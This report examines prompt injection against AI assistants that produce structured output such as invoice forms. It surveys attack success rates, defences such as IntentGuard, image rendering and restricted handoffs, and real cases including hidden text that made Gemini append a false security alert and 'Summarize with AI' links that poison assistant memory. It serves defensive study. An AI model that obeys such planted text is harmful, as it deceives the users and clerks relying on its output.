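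In an academic test on AgentDojo, Zhang and colleagues first tried seven fixed templates, which succeeded in 0.0% of cases against Claude Opus 4.7, 0.8% against GPT-5.5 and 1.5% against the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. They then used two automated methods that adapted to the model's responses, and hired seven experts who spent 144 hours writing attacks. They tried every attack they had discovered on each model, and counted a case as a success for the attacker if any of them worked. On the banking tasks, attackers succeeded in 14.3% of cases against Opus 4.7, 19.0% against GPT-5.5 and 97.6% against Haiku 4.5. The attackers' persistence may not explain the whole difference, because the fixed test covered more kinds of task. The result for Haiku 4.5 matters for form-filling because a company that processes thousands of emails has a reason to choose a small, cheap model.

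These tests mostly measure harmful actions, such as leaking data or making a payment. An instruction to recommend a telephone call looks much more innocent, so models may comply with it more often. The closest evidence for a text field is still the test in which Koide and colleagues had models name the brand on a phishing page. The obedience rates also leave out cases in which a model copies an instruction into its output.

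### Defences before the field is written

Several defences act on the planted text or the model before anything reaches the form, and each depends on some feature of an attack. The false notice of new bank details has few of these features because it is visible, reads like normal correspondence and may contain no command to the model.

| Defence | What it acts on | What happens to the false notice |
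|---|---|---|
| Removing hidden text | Words that a person cannot see | It stays, because anyone can see it |
| Marking outside text | The model's ability to tell data from instructions | The model treats it as data and reports it |
| Detection | Text that resembles an attack on the model | It probably passes as ordinary business mail |
| Training | The model's readiness to obey outside text | The model has no command to resist |
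| Listing intended instructions | Commands that the model is about to follow | It is not on the list |
| Rendering text as an image | The influence of written commands | The model reads the number from the image |

The program should remove hidden text, because there is little legitimate reason for an invoice to contain words the clerk cannot see. It can delete non-printing characters and compare the colour of the text with its background. These checks catch only disguised attacks. Microsoft points out that even a plain text file with no formatting can carry an injection.

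Microsoft's Spotlighting method marks outside text by putting a random marker before and after it, inserting a special character between all the words, or converting it into an encoding that the model can decode, such as Base64. The system prompt then tells the model not to obey anything in the marked text. Microsoft describes this as a probabilistic defence, meaning that it makes an attack less likely to succeed but cannot guarantee that it will fail. Kang and colleagues tested a simpler, related defence, a prompt that tells the model which part of its input to execute and which to process. With fixed attacks on AgentDojo, it lowered the attack success rate against Qwen3-32B only from 46.8% to 45.2%. Spotlighting may do better because it changes the text itself.

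A detector inspects outside text before the model acts on it. Microsoft's Prompt Shields is a classifier trained on known injection techniques in several languages. Anthropic's detectors, which it calls probes, reduced successful attempts in the coding test with Opus 5 from 0.56% to 0.18%, and affected scenarios from 13 to 4. When Anthropic combined probes with a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls, no attack in the browser test succeeded. The accounts-payable assistant makes no tool calls, so only the probes could help it. Detectors can differ greatly in quality. In an older browser test, where an adaptive attacker had 100 attempts per environment, Anthropic measured a success rate of 8.0% against Claude Opus 4.5 alone, 7.6% with its earlier safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones.

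Zhang and colleagues compared three published tools on GPT-5.4 mini, using attacks that succeeded in 82.1% of cases without a defence. PromptLocate, which finds and deletes planted passages, left the rate at 82.1%. DataSentinel, which blocks suspicious inputs, lowered it to 64.3%. DataFilter, which rewrites the document to remove injections, lowered it to 32.1%, but the model's score on the legitimate task fell from 98% to 88%. A conventional fraud filter might protect the clerk better than any of these, since it can flag an unfamiliar sender or telephone number without looking for a command to the model.

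OpenAI trains the model to resist injections that an automated attacker generates, while still completing legitimate tasks, and Astra's lower rates suggest that this helps. The training does not help when the model copies an instruction from the document into an output field, because the developer asked it to record what the sender announces and which number to call.

Zhang and colleagues note, citing earlier work, that attackers have got past nearly every published defence by adapting to it. Both of the following proposals therefore include adaptive tests.

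### Listing the instructions a model intends to follow

Kang and colleagues argue that an instruction in an email causes harm only if the model intends to follow it. A detector that looks for anything resembling an instruction would flag a professor's email about how to submit homework, even when the model was only summarising it. Their system, IntentGuard, works in three steps:

1. The model lists the instructions it intends to follow.
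2. A program compares each listed instruction with short stretches of the input to find where it came from.
3. If the instruction overlaps with untrusted text, the program asks the user to confirm it, or masks the suspicious passage and runs the model again.

The list comes from the model's written reasoning, which IntentGuard steers. IntentGuard starts the reasoning with a sentence that introduces a list of instructions. When the model tries to stop reasoning, IntentGuard replaces the stop signal with a request to revise the list. It also includes a worked example in the prompt. In the most effective example, a planted instruction was missing from the first list but appeared in the revised one. This teaches the model to disclose an instruction it decides to follow partway through its reasoning.

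The researchers tested two open-weight models on AgentDojo and on Mind2Web, a set of website tasks. In the strongest attack, another language model repeatedly rewrote the planted text, taking the victim model's reasoning into account.

| Model and test | Attack success without defence | With IntentGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, AgentDojo | 72.3% | 9.2% |
| Qwen3-32B, Mind2Web | 100.0% | 8.5% |
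| gpt-oss-20B, AgentDojo | 73.1% | 10.4% |
| gpt-oss-20B, Mind2Web | 72.6% | 10.9% |

IntentGuard raised no false alarms. Without attacks, it lowered task performance in only one of the four settings, from 84.0% to 81.0%.

The method depends on the model listing its intentions truthfully. Kang and colleagues checked this for Qwen3-32B on AgentDojo under the strongest attack, counting both the user's instructions and the planted ones. The model carried out 10.9% of the instructions without having listed them. The researchers consider this share small, but the model carried out only 30.2% of all the instructions, so more than a third of those it carried out were missing from its list.

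Even a perfect list would not catch the false notice. The assistant is following the developer's instruction to extract eight fields from an email. It is not following an instruction to telephone anyone, so the program finds no instruction from the email and lets the form through.

### Rendering text as an image

Zhang and colleagues exploit the fact that developers teach models to follow instructions mainly with written examples, whereas images usually appear in training as something to describe or answer questions about. To test whether this affects which instructions models follow, the researchers gave six models two incompatible instructions, such as to write about a cat and to write about a dog, with one as text and the other in an image. All six models followed either instruction nearly every time when it was given alone, but when given both, they were between 2 and 300 times as likely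 to follow the text instruction as the image one.

The resulting defence, Pictionary, turns all outside text into an image of black letters on a white background, while the developer's and user's instructions remain text. It does not remove or rephrase anything, so if an attacker hid words in white and the parser extracted them, Pictionary would print them in black for the model to read. An image of the page as the clerk sees it would not show them.

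With fixed attacks, rendering reduced success for most of the ten models and never increased it. In a test with documents that users supply, the rate for GPT-5.4 mini fell from 75.0% to 0.0%, but for Grok 4.3 it fell only from 100.0% to 64.3%. The researchers then used their whole collection of adaptive attacks on AgentDojo's banking tasks, including attacks designed for images:

| Model | Attack success with text | With images |
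|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14.3% | 11.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 97.6% | 9.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 19.0% | 16.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 83.3% | 31.0% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 77.8% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 100.0% | 97.8% |

The benefit is large for some weaker models and small for the two strongest, which already resisted most attacks. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite gained almost nothing. The protection could also fade as training changes. When Zhang and colleagues trained three open-weight models on harmless instructions in images, the success rate of attacks through images rose by 13 to 19 percentage points. Training models to operate a computer from screenshots may unintentionally have the same effect.

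In the researchers' measurements, rendering at most doubled the cost of running the model. It barely affected performance on customer-service tasks, but on a software repair test, GPT-5.4 mini lost 10 percentage points and Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 9, while Kimi-K2.6 lost none. Software repair requires the model to reproduce existing code exactly, and one misread character can break an otherwise correct fix.

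Invoices pose a similar problem, because totals, account numbers and telephone numbers also have to be exact. Zhang and colleagues warn that reading errors in such material can appear as confident wrong answers, which a schema check would not catch. Many invoices also arrive as scans, which are already images, so rendering offers no protection against a command planted in them.

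## What has been seen in real products?

Most public reports of planted text in commercial products concern assistants that answer in prose, such as email summarisers, rather than forms with named fields. A prose summary resembles a free-text field in that it can hold any sentence and appears under a heading the vendor wrote. Some reports describe a researcher's demonstration, and others describe text that somebody planted for their own gain.

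### A false security alert in Gmail

Google's Gemini for Workspace can summarise an email when the recipient clicks a button in Gmail. In July 2025, a researcher showed that the sender could use this feature to display a false security alert. The researcher, whom Android Authority's *Beware! Research shows Gmail's AI email summaries can be hacked* (2025) identifies as blurrylogic, submitted the finding to 0DIN, a Mozilla programme that rewards people for reporting flaws in AI products. Figueroa (2025), in *Phishing For Gemini*, described the attack for 0DIN:

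1. The sender writes an ordinary email and adds a passage in white letters with a font size of zero. The passage claims to come from an administrator and tells Gemini to end its answer with a particular warning.
2. The recipient opens the email and sees blank space where the passage is.
3. The recipient asks for a summary, and Gemini receives the email's underlying code, including the hidden passage.
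4. Gemini summarises the email and adds the warning at the end, word for word.

The warning told the recipient that their Gmail password was compromised and gave a phone number to call with a reference code. In this report's terms, this was an obeyed instruction. The warning was plausible because it concerned a Google account and appeared in Google's own panel. The email needed no link or attachment, so a spam filter had little to detect.

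This was a demonstration, and Figueroa does not say how many attempts it took. In August, Knutsson (2025) reported in *Google AI email summaries can be hacked to hide phishing attacks* that Google had not observed anyone exploiting the technique and was deploying updated safeguards. Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025), dated 13 June, four weeks before 0DIN's report, already includes the longer list of defences that Android Authority presents as Google's reply to the finding. In June, Google was still rolling out one of these defences, classifiers that look for malicious instructions in emails and files, so the demonstration may not have faced all of them.

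Another of the June measures checks the web addresses in Gemini's answers and replaces suspicious ones with "suspicious link removed". Google described no similar check for telephone numbers, and the false alert contained a telephone number but no link. Figueroa recommended scanning Gemini's output for telephone numbers, links and urgent security language. That might work for email summaries, which seldom need to contain a security alert. But on the accounts-payable form, it would flag every genuine invoice with a contact number.

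According to Google's help page, when Google's defences detect malicious content, Gemini warns the user and may leave the content out of its answer or not answer at all. In *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, Gavish (2026) wrote for Google that indirect injection is not a problem a company can solve once and then stop working on. Google now reproduces publicly disclosed attacks, generates variants of them, and simulates attacks on products such as Gmail and Docs with and without each new defence. Gavish says that attacks on Gemini succeed less often as a result but gives no rates, so outsiders cannot tell how well an email like the one in 0DIN's report would work today.

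If constrained decoding had held Gemini's output to a JSON schema, Gemini could not have added the warning after the end of the JSON. It could still have written the warning as the last sentence of a `summary` field, and the output would have matched the schema.

### Emails that target the assistant and its user

Criminals have also hidden instructions in phishing emails, according to findings that the email security company Barracuda published on 7 October 2026 and Infosecurity Magazine covered. One email had the same mailbox as sender and recipient, which made it look like internal correspondence. It came from a public-sector domain, which helped it pass filters that rely on a sender's reputation. The message included a password-protected attachment and its password. Opening the attachment would have led to stolen credentials or malware.

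The hidden text was there in case the recipient overlooked the message. An assistant summarising the inbox might follow it and present the email as legitimate or urgent, sending the recipient back to the attachment. In the Gmail demonstration, by contrast, the summary contained everything the attacker needed the victim to read.

Barracuda also described an invoice email much like the one in the accounts office. A hidden block told the summarising model to add a false priority action that changed a vendor's payment details, so that an employee might wire money to the attacker. This is the closest reported case to the fraudster's sentence under "Recommended action", because the attacker asked for an action item, not just a misleading summary. Infosecurity Magazine does not say which assistant the attacker targeted or whether its output was prose or a set of fields. It also does not report that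 any model added the action or that any employee followed it.

Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was. It also has a commercial interest in the threat, and its *Threat Spotlight* (2025) promotes its email protection as able to adapt quickly to threats such as prompt injection. The examples are evidence that attackers have tried the method, but not of how often they try it or how well it works.

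The company found that attackers often hid instructions in HTML comments, invisible text, zero-width characters and Base64-encoded data. It recommended removing hidden elements from emails before a model reads them, checking the model's output, and requiring human approval for payments and changes to vendor records.

### Links that write the user's message

Some web pages have a "Summarize with AI" button that opens an assistant such as Copilot or ChatGPT. The button is a link, and its address contains a prompt that the assistant loads when the user clicks. Microsoft's *AI Recommendation Poisoning* (2026) describes businesses that use these prompts to promote themselves. Along with the request for a summary, they include an instruction for the assistant to remember the business as a trusted source.

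The attack targets the assistant's memory, the facts and preferences it saves from one conversation for use in later ones. The user sees an ordinary summary. If the assistant saves the instruction, it may favour the business when the user asks for a recommendation weeks later.

Over 60 days, Microsoft's researchers examined links to AI assistants in email traffic. They found more than 50 different prompts (50 by another count in the same post) from 31 companies in 14 industries, including health and finance. All the companies were real businesses, and one sold security products. The most aggressive prompts instructed the assistant to save complete advertising copy. A freely available software package supplied ready-made buttons, which may explain why so many unrelated businesses used similar wording.

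Microsoft observed these attempts but does not report how many people clicked or how many assistants saved the instruction. Its story of a finance chief who signs a costly contract with the promoted supplier is invented. The company did test the method on a fictitious website, and The Decoder's *Some "Summarize with AI" buttons are secretly injecting ads* reproduces a screenshot in which an assistant has saved that site as the user's preferred source.

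Microsoft says the method's effectiveness varied between assistants and over time. In several cases, Microsoft's researchers could no longer reproduce behaviour that others had reported. Copilot has general defences against injection and also lets users inspect and delete saved memories.

In the notation C = ⟨s, u, d⟩, the text in a prefilled link becomes part of u, the user's own message, whereas text planted in an email or a retrieved web page is part of d, the material to work on. Marking outside documents as untrusted therefore does not stop an injection through a prefilled link, unless the application also distinguishes prompts that came from a link from those the user typed.

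The assistants in Microsoft's report answered in prose, but an application that fills in forms could also have a memory. It might fill a field called `recommended_supplier` with a preference saved weeks earlier, when the user clicked a link. The user would not find the source by searching the documents used to fill in the form.

A link can also carry instructions after the # sign in its address, where the text normally points to a place within a page. Darktrace's *How email delivered prompt injection attacks can target enterprise AI* explains that attackers can add such instructions to a legitimate website's address. An AI assistant in the browser may then insert phishing links or false contact details into its answer. Darktrace, which also sells security products, describes a possible attack and gives no count of victims. The false contact details would fit a field like `contact_phone` unchanged.

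### Planted text on the open web

Forcepoint, another security company, found ten instructions planted on web pages, as reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents*. Some targeted agents that can make payments or run commands. One contained full instructions for a $5,000 PayPal payment, and another was a command for a coding assistant to delete files.

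Two of the ten would mainly affect what a reader sees. One told the model to credit the page's content to a particular person and encourage the user to hire him as a consultant. The other claimed that the copyright owner had forbidden the model to answer questions about the page. Forcepoint's Mayur Sewani considers a browser assistant low-risk if it can only summarise, but that assessment leaves out what a person may do after reading the summary. The magazine does not report that any assistant obeyed the instructions.

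Forcepoint's ten examples cannot show how common such text is. Khodayari and Acharya used a much broader sample:

1. They took about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. This gave them 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (a host is roughly one website).
2. They searched the pages and the accompanying server data for 3,963 phrases typical of injections, such as commands to ignore earlier instructions.
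3. Two reviewers checked the 27,860 matches, sorting similar ones into groups, and removed tutorials, news articles and other text that only discussed injection.

This left 12,075 instances on 9,676 pages across 285 hosts, or about eight pages in every million. The study's total of 15,387 instances also includes 3,312 from Censys and Shodan, two search services for internet-connected machines. The researchers found these by searching directly for the phrases, so they help to describe the attacks but not to estimate their prevalence.

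The search could find only text that addresses a model in familiar words. It would miss a false notice of new bank details, which contains no such wording, however common these notices were. This limitation probably helps explain why 99% of the instances found tried to override the model's task. The archive contains public web pages, so the search also did not cover companies' incoming emails and invoices.

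Khodayari and Acharya sorted the instances by apparent purpose. An instance can count under more than one purpose.

| Purpose of the planted text | Instances | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the system, mostly by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Restrict the use of personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Expose visitors that are AI systems | 3,096 | 245 |
| Override the task, with no clear further purpose | 2,632 | 121 |
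| Promote a product, a source or a person | 1,521 | 139 |
| Obtain secrets | 13 | 10 |

Much of this text would be of little use to a fraudster, because a clerk would notice a form full of random numbers. The promotional instances are closer to the accounts-office case, but a single website can account for most of a count. The study found 542 instances that tried to get the model to cite a particular source, and nearly all of them seem to come from one template on one host. Another template, which told the model to send the user to a different website, occurred 1,262 times, all on one host.

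Site operators planted the text in 80.6% of instances in the Common Crawl sample. Contributors, such as people who post job advertisements, planted it in 17.6%, and users who left comments did so in 1.8%.

About 70% of all instances were in parts of a page that a browser does not display. More than half were in HTTP headers, which a server sends along with a page. An application that gives the model only the text of the page would leave these out. In the displayed parts, the most common disguise was text in a colour close to the background, with 2,397 instances.

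In 5,200 trials, 13 models summarised web pages containing planted text. Compliance with the planted text was highest, at 8%, when the input was plain text, and between 0.2% and 1.1% when the input kept some of the page's structure. A parser that discards this structure may therefore make planted text more effective. The models wrote prose summaries, so the trials did not test the effect of an output schema.

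The counts and trials do not measure how many readers acted on planted text. An archived page contains no record of whether an assistant read it, what the assistant then displayed, or whether anyone followed the advice. Answering those questions would require records from the vendors and the people or companies affected.

### Scores for papers and job applicants

Evaluation forms are the clearest example of structured output. A model reads a paper or a job application and returns a score, perhaps with a few sentences of explanation. The person who wrote the document benefits from a high score, so an attack does not require an outsider.

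*Prompt Injection 2.0* (McHugh, Šekrst and Cefalu, 2025) mentions that researchers have hidden instructions in their academic papers to obtain favourable reviews from AI systems. The paper presents this as a real incident, not a demonstration, but does not report whether any review or score changed.

Job applicants can do the same. Barracuda described a résumé with hidden text that told a screening tool to rate the candidate 10 out of 10. Khodayari and Acharya found 48 instances that promoted a job candidate, on 40 pages and 23 hosts. That count is a poor measure of how common the practice is among job applications, because a résumé sent privately to an employer would not normally appear in a public web archive. The study also found 502 instances that demanded a positive review, but did not tie them to academic papers.

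Employers also plant text. Khodayari and Acharya describe recruitment systems with instructions intended to catch applicants who use AI agents to apply. A typical instruction is for any AI system that reads it to include a certain word in its response. If the agent complies, the word appears in a field of the completed application. The applicant may not notice it, but the employer will read it and know that a model wrote the application.

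None of these accounts names the review or screening product, describes a vendor's response or measures how far hidden text raised a score. Koide and colleagues' phishing experiment is comparable in that a phisher also wants a favourable verdict on a document they wrote, but success rates for review scores or candidate ratings could be quite different. Koide and colleagues also knew the right answer for every page, whereas an editor or recruiter usually has no correct score to compare with the model's.

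A recruiter who sees a 10 on the form cannot tell whether the model gave it because of the applicant's experience or because of the hidden text, since 10 is a valid score that a strong candidate might deserve. The hidden text does not have to appear in the output, so the scan for telephone numbers, links and urgent language that Figueroa recommended for Gemini would find nothing to flag.

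## Which fields can be made safe by limiting what they may contain?

If the score field in a recruitment form accepts only whole numbers from 0 to 10, it cannot display an instruction. Text hidden in an applicant's résumé can at most change which of the eleven numbers appears. Several research groups have built defences on this idea, mostly to protect models that use tools. Limiting fields this way is less effective for forms that people read, because a valid number can be enough to harm a person.

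### Two models and a narrow channel

In April 2023, the programmer Simon Willison proposed the Dual LLM pattern, which divides an assistant into two models. The *privileged* model plans the work and uses the tools but never reads outside documents. The *quarantined* model reads the documents but has no tools, so it cannot act even if planted text takes it over. This is a form of privilege separation, a technique from operating systems.

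In Willison's pattern, the privileged model never receives the documents' contents. If the quarantined model summarises an email, the program stores the summary in a variable that the privileged model can pass to the user but cannot read. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) points out that this works for summaries but not for tasks in which a document determines the next step. A bug-fixing assistant, for instance, would have to guess what the bug was.

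In this design, the quarantined model can send the privileged model a *handoff*, a set of fields that may contain only integers, decimal numbers, booleans, choices from a list that the developer has vetted, or short lists of such values. Free text is not allowed. The provider's structured output feature enforces these types.

The researchers built three assistants this way, and the handoff was different in each:

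- A shopping assistant receives two scores from 0 to 10 for each customer review, one for how strongly the review supports the product and one for how relevant it is. It then takes the median of each score.
- A calendar assistant receives a list of the times that the other person suggested, chosen from fixed one-hour slots.
- A bug-fixing assistant receives the type of bug and a list of suspicious places in the code. The quarantined model identifies each file by its position in a numbered list, and ordinary code looks up the name.

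They published the method in September 2025, and these results come from a later revision of the paper:

| Assistant and model | Tasks completed, undefended | Tasks completed, defended | Attack success, undefended | Attack success, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping, GPT-4o | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0.0% |
| Calendar, GPT-4o | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0.0% |
| Bug fixing, GPT-5.2 | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0.0% |

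The restriction did not measurably reduce performance in the first two tasks, where the assistant needed only a few numbers or times. Bug reports often explain a problem in ways that the handoff could not express, and the assistant fixed about a third fewer bugs under the restriction.

The zeros follow largely from the design, since the planted sentence cannot reach the model that acts. They also cover only particular kinds of harm. In the calendar test, an attack counted as successful if private calendar entries appeared in an outgoing email. The assistant still copies a free-text description of the meeting, including its location, into the user's calendar, so a false meeting link could reach the user without counting as a successful attack. Jacob and colleagues say that their method does not prevent deception through false information.

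Willison's email summary has the same weakness, because the design keeps the fraudster's sentence away from the privileged model but still shows it to the clerk. To protect the clerk, a developer has to restrict what the quarantined model can put on the screen, just as they would restrict what it can pass to the privileged model.

### How much a field can carry

If a field can hold n different values, an attacker who fully controls it can choose among n outcomes. The most information the field can carry is

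capacity = log₂ n bits.

One bit is a choice between two possibilities, and each additional bit doubles the number of possibilities. For the accounts-payable form:

| Field | Possible values | Maximum capacity |
|---|---|---|
| `bank_details_changed` | 2 | 1 bit |
| `category` | 8 | 3 bits |
| `due_date`, within one year | 365 | 8.5 bits |
| `invoice_total`, from 0.01 to 100,000.00 | 10 million | 23.3 bits |
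| `contact_phone`, seven digits | 10 million | 23.3 bits |
| `contact_phone`, ten digits | 10 billion | 33.2 bits |
| `recommended_action`, 60 characters | 95⁶⁰ | 394 bits |

The last row assumes that each character is one of the 95 printable characters on an English keyboard. Most of the possible combinations are gibberish, but they include every 60-character instruction the fraudster could write in English.

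The capacities of separate fields add up. A yes-or-no field and a choice of eight categories together carry at most 4 bits, or 16 combinations. A list of 60 single-letter values is effectively a free-text field, which is why Jacob and colleagues limit the length of lists. An integer without an upper limit can also encode any message, although something would have to decode it, so developers should set a range for every number.

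*Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) describes UCM, a system that substitutes placeholders for the parts of a web page that outsiders could have written. The agent can ask a quarantined model about a placeholder, but the answer must be a yes or no, a number within a stated range, a date, or a choice from at most ten options. The agent can ask about each placeholder at most five times per task. Five choices from ten options carry about 17 bits, enough to select one of 100,000 outcomes, and numbers from a wide range can carry more.

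Sometimes a program needs to treat one of these answers as trusted. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, describe how to do this in LLMbda, a small formal language for programs that use models. Every value in LLMbda carries a label that records whether it is untrusted or secret, and anything computed from that value inherits the label. In one example, a program has to reply to an email and put the email's category in the subject line:

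1. The program gives the email to a model in a separate conversation and asks it for one tag from a fixed set.
2. The answer carries the label "untrusted", because it depends on the email. The function that sends mail would refuse it as a subject.
3. The program maps the answer to one of the permitted tags.
4. A command called `endorse` changes the label to trusted, and the reply goes out with the subject "general".

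An attacker can influence which of the n tags appears, which conveys at most log₂ n bits, but cannot add a word to the subject. `endorse` changes a value's label but not the value itself, so without the third step it would mark a whole sentence from the attacker as trusted. Garby and colleagues also prove that endorsing a value in this way cannot expose data labelled secret.

Release appears to make an agent more useful. Garby and colleagues tested an agent written in LLMbda on AgentDojo's banking tasks, where it resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. Without `endorse`, it completed 30 of 48 runs instead of 36 with one model, and 26 instead of 31 with another. The runs covered only 16 different tasks, so these differences could be due to chance.

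### Equal capacity, unequal harm

In the table above, the invoice total and the seven-digit telephone number have the same capacity. The clerk can discover a changed total by comparing the invoice with the purchase order. But if the fraudster changes the telephone number, a clerk who calls that number to check the bank details reaches the fraudster.

Jacob and colleagues allow integers in a handoff because an integer cannot contain a command. That is a good reason when a model receives the number, but a clerk who sees digits in a field named `contact_phone` already knows what to do with them, so the attacker doesn't need to supply a command. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) describes a similar case in which an invoice contains an attacker's payment account. An agent can follow the user's plan without obeying any planted instruction and still pay the attacker.

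Even a field limited to true or false can be dangerous. Suppose a fraudulent invoice contains a new account number and planted text that makes the model set `bank_details_changed` to false. The clerk sees "Bank details changed? No", which contains none of the fraudster's words, and may pay the account on the invoice.

Nikolić and colleagues found comparable attacks when they assumed an attacker could control every answer from the quarantined model. In one, a user asks the agent to invite a colleague to a code repository called "dotfiles". The agent can't read the repository names, so it asks whether each one is "dotfiles" and accepts the first yes. An attacker who turns one no into a yes can make the agent invite the colleague to the wrong repository. In *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use*, Seip, Markovinović and Hein (2026) therefore argue that limiting capacity is not enough, because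 one bit can decide which branch of a plan an agent takes.

Capacity is still a useful measure because it shows how many outcomes the developer has to check. If a field allows eight categories, the developer can consider what would happen if an attacker chose each one. For example, a false category might put a paper invoice in the wrong budget. The developer can't check ten million telephone numbers this way, and so needs a rule about where the number may come from.

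### Whether planted instructions fail strict formats

Yu, Cheng and Liu (2026), in *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing*, make a stronger claim for formats. They argue that the data an agent needs always has a particular form, such as a date or an email address, and that planted instructions cannot meet such requirements. Their defence has two parts:

- **Parsing:** Before the agent uses a tool, a model states what data it expects back, in what format and within what limits, such as an age between 0 and 120. A model then extracts only that data from the result, and the agent never sees the rest.
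- **Tool check:** Some tasks, such as summarising an email, need a long piece of text. The program shows the text to a model and watches whether it triggers a tool call. If it does, a model removes the passage responsible.

They tested the defence on AgentDojo with three models and three fixed styles of attack:

| Model | Measure | No defence | Parsing only | Parsing, then tool check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
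| gpt-oss-120b | Average attack success | 7.9% | 1.7% | 0.2% |
| | Tasks completed without attacks | 61.9% | 54.6% | 48.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70b | Average attack success | 10.5% | 1.6% | 0.3% |
| | Tasks completed without attacks | 49.5% | 38.1% | 28.9% |
| Qwen3-32b | Average attack success | 10.3% | 0.8% | 0.1% |
| | Tasks completed without attacks | 83.5% | 63.9% | 45.4% |

The averages include runs with no attack, which count as zero, so the rates for the three attacks alone are a third higher. Against the most effective attack style, the full defence reduced the rate for gpt-oss-120b from 26.5% to 0.5%. However, Qwen3-32b completed only about half as many ordinary tasks with the defence as without it. Yu and colleagues did not test attackers who adapted to the defence.

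The tests support the claim for one kind of planted text, an instruction for an agent to use a tool, which doesn't fit in a date field. The claim fails when the attacker only needs to supply a value, because a false telephone number or city can have the right form.

Yu and colleagues give a counterexample in discussing the limits of their work. A user asks an agent to send a payment to Doctor John, and planted text supplies the attacker's email address as the doctor's. The address has the right format and the agent uses only the tools it should, so the defence does not stop the attack. They note that AgentDojo mainly tests for unauthorised tool use, so the low rates in the table are weak evidence about this kind of attack.

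The tool check would also miss the false notice of new bank details, because the notice triggers no tool call.

### Letting the application write the sentence

A developer can restrict a free-text field by writing every permitted sentence in advance and having the model choose one. Jacob and colleagues' bug-fixing assistant works similarly. A planner that sees the handoff but not the bug report writes three possible plans in ordinary language, and a judge that has seen the report returns only the number of the best plan. A misleading report can still affect the plans through the handoff, for example by pointing to the wrong file. It can also influence which plan the judge picks, but the report's author cannot put their own sentence into a plan.

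For `recommended_action`, the schema could permit these four values:

| Value from the model | Sentence on the screen |
|---|---|
| `pay_as_usual` | Pay by the due date. |
| `check_total` | Compare the total with the purchase order before paying. |
| `confirm_bank_details` | Call the supplier on the number in our records before paying. Do not use a number from the email. |
| `ask_supervisor` | Ask a supervisor to review this invoice. |

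The field now carries 2 bits instead of 394, and the fraudster cannot put a telephone number in it. If the developer wants the sentence to include a number, the application should insert it from the supplier's record. If the model instead filled in a blank in a template, such as "Call ___ before paying", the fraudster could still get a number into the blank.

An attacker can still get the model to choose the wrong sentence, and would want it to choose `pay_as_usual`. The model should therefore be able to add a precaution but not remove one. If ordinary code detects a different account number, the screen should show the sentence about bank details whatever the model selected. The attack can then work only in cases that the code does not check, such as a bill for goods that never arrived.

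### Checking a value against a trusted record

No one can write a list of acceptable telephone numbers for suppliers in general, but the company already has the correct number for each supplier it deals with. Seip and colleagues use such records in SA-CUA, an agent that operates a computer through its screen. When the agent needs a value from an untrusted part of the screen, it follows two steps:

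1. A component that has not seen the value works out what would be acceptable, using only trusted sources such as the user's request or a contact book.
2. Ordinary code puts the value into a standard form and compares it with that expectation. If they match, the agent may use the value.

The order prevents the value from influencing its own check. If the program instead used a second model to judge whether the value looked right, an attacker could write a value meant to persuade that model, for example a package name containing the words "this is the right package". With the two-step check, an attacker can make a genuine value fail but can't get a value of their own choosing accepted.

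To test this, Seip and colleagues wrote 78 tasks in which the planted value had the same type as the correct one, such as an email address closely resembling a colleague's. They compared SA-CUA with an unprotected agent and with CaMeL-CUA, an earlier design that also restricts the types a quarantined model may return. The last column shows results on a separate set of 99 web tasks with no attacks.

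| Model | Agent | Attack success | Tasks completed under attack | Tasks completed, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | Unprotected | 43.6% | 53.4% | 90.9% |
| | CaMeL-CUA | 0.0% | 18.8% | 9.1% |
| | SA-CUA | 0.0% | 50.9% | 50.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Unprotected | 38.5% | 60.3% | 91.9% |
| | CaMeL-CUA | 0.0% | 29.5% | 19.2% |
| | SA-CUA | 0.0% | 69.2% | 49.5% |

The unprotected agents often accepted planted values, even though the values contained no unusual text. CaMeL-CUA also resisted every attack, so the comparison does not prove that checking records is safer than restricting types, but it suggests that checking records preserves more of an agent's usefulness. Even so, SA-CUA completed only about half of the ordinary web tasks, and many of the tasks it did not complete depended on information that no trusted source could confirm.

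In a smaller test of ten difficult tasks, Claude Sonnet 5 twice sent a sales report to an impersonator after receiving a phishing email from an address that resembled a colleague's. Claude Opus 5 resisted all ten attacks. Checking the addresses against a contact book would have exposed both fakes without relying on the model's judgement.

The accounts-payable application can use the same method, but it has to find the right record first. It can look for a record whose supplier name exactly matches the one in the email. The fraudster controls the email, so they can choose which supplier's record appears, but the telephone number in that record will still be genuine. If more than one record matches, the application should tell the clerk rather than take the first. The method can fail if staff update telephone numbers from incoming emails, because the fraudster can get the record changed before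 sending the invoice.

### Having a person approve free text

Some answers are not on a list or in a record. When Nikolić and colleagues tested UCM on 41 types of task in GitLab, a website for managing code, the models marked four as impossible. All four required free text from masked parts of a page, such as the names of the main contributors to a project.

For these cases, UCM lets the quarantined model answer in free text if the user agrees. The user sees the agent's question, the original content and the proposed answer, and can approve, reject or edit the answer before the agent receives it. With this option, the agent completed as many tasks as one without any defence.

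UCM's security then depends on the user never approving malicious text. It is reasonable to expect users to reject a command to a model, because it looks out of place in an answer to "Who are the main contributors?". This is much less reasonable to expect in the accounts office, where the fraudster wrote the text to convince the kind of person who approves it.

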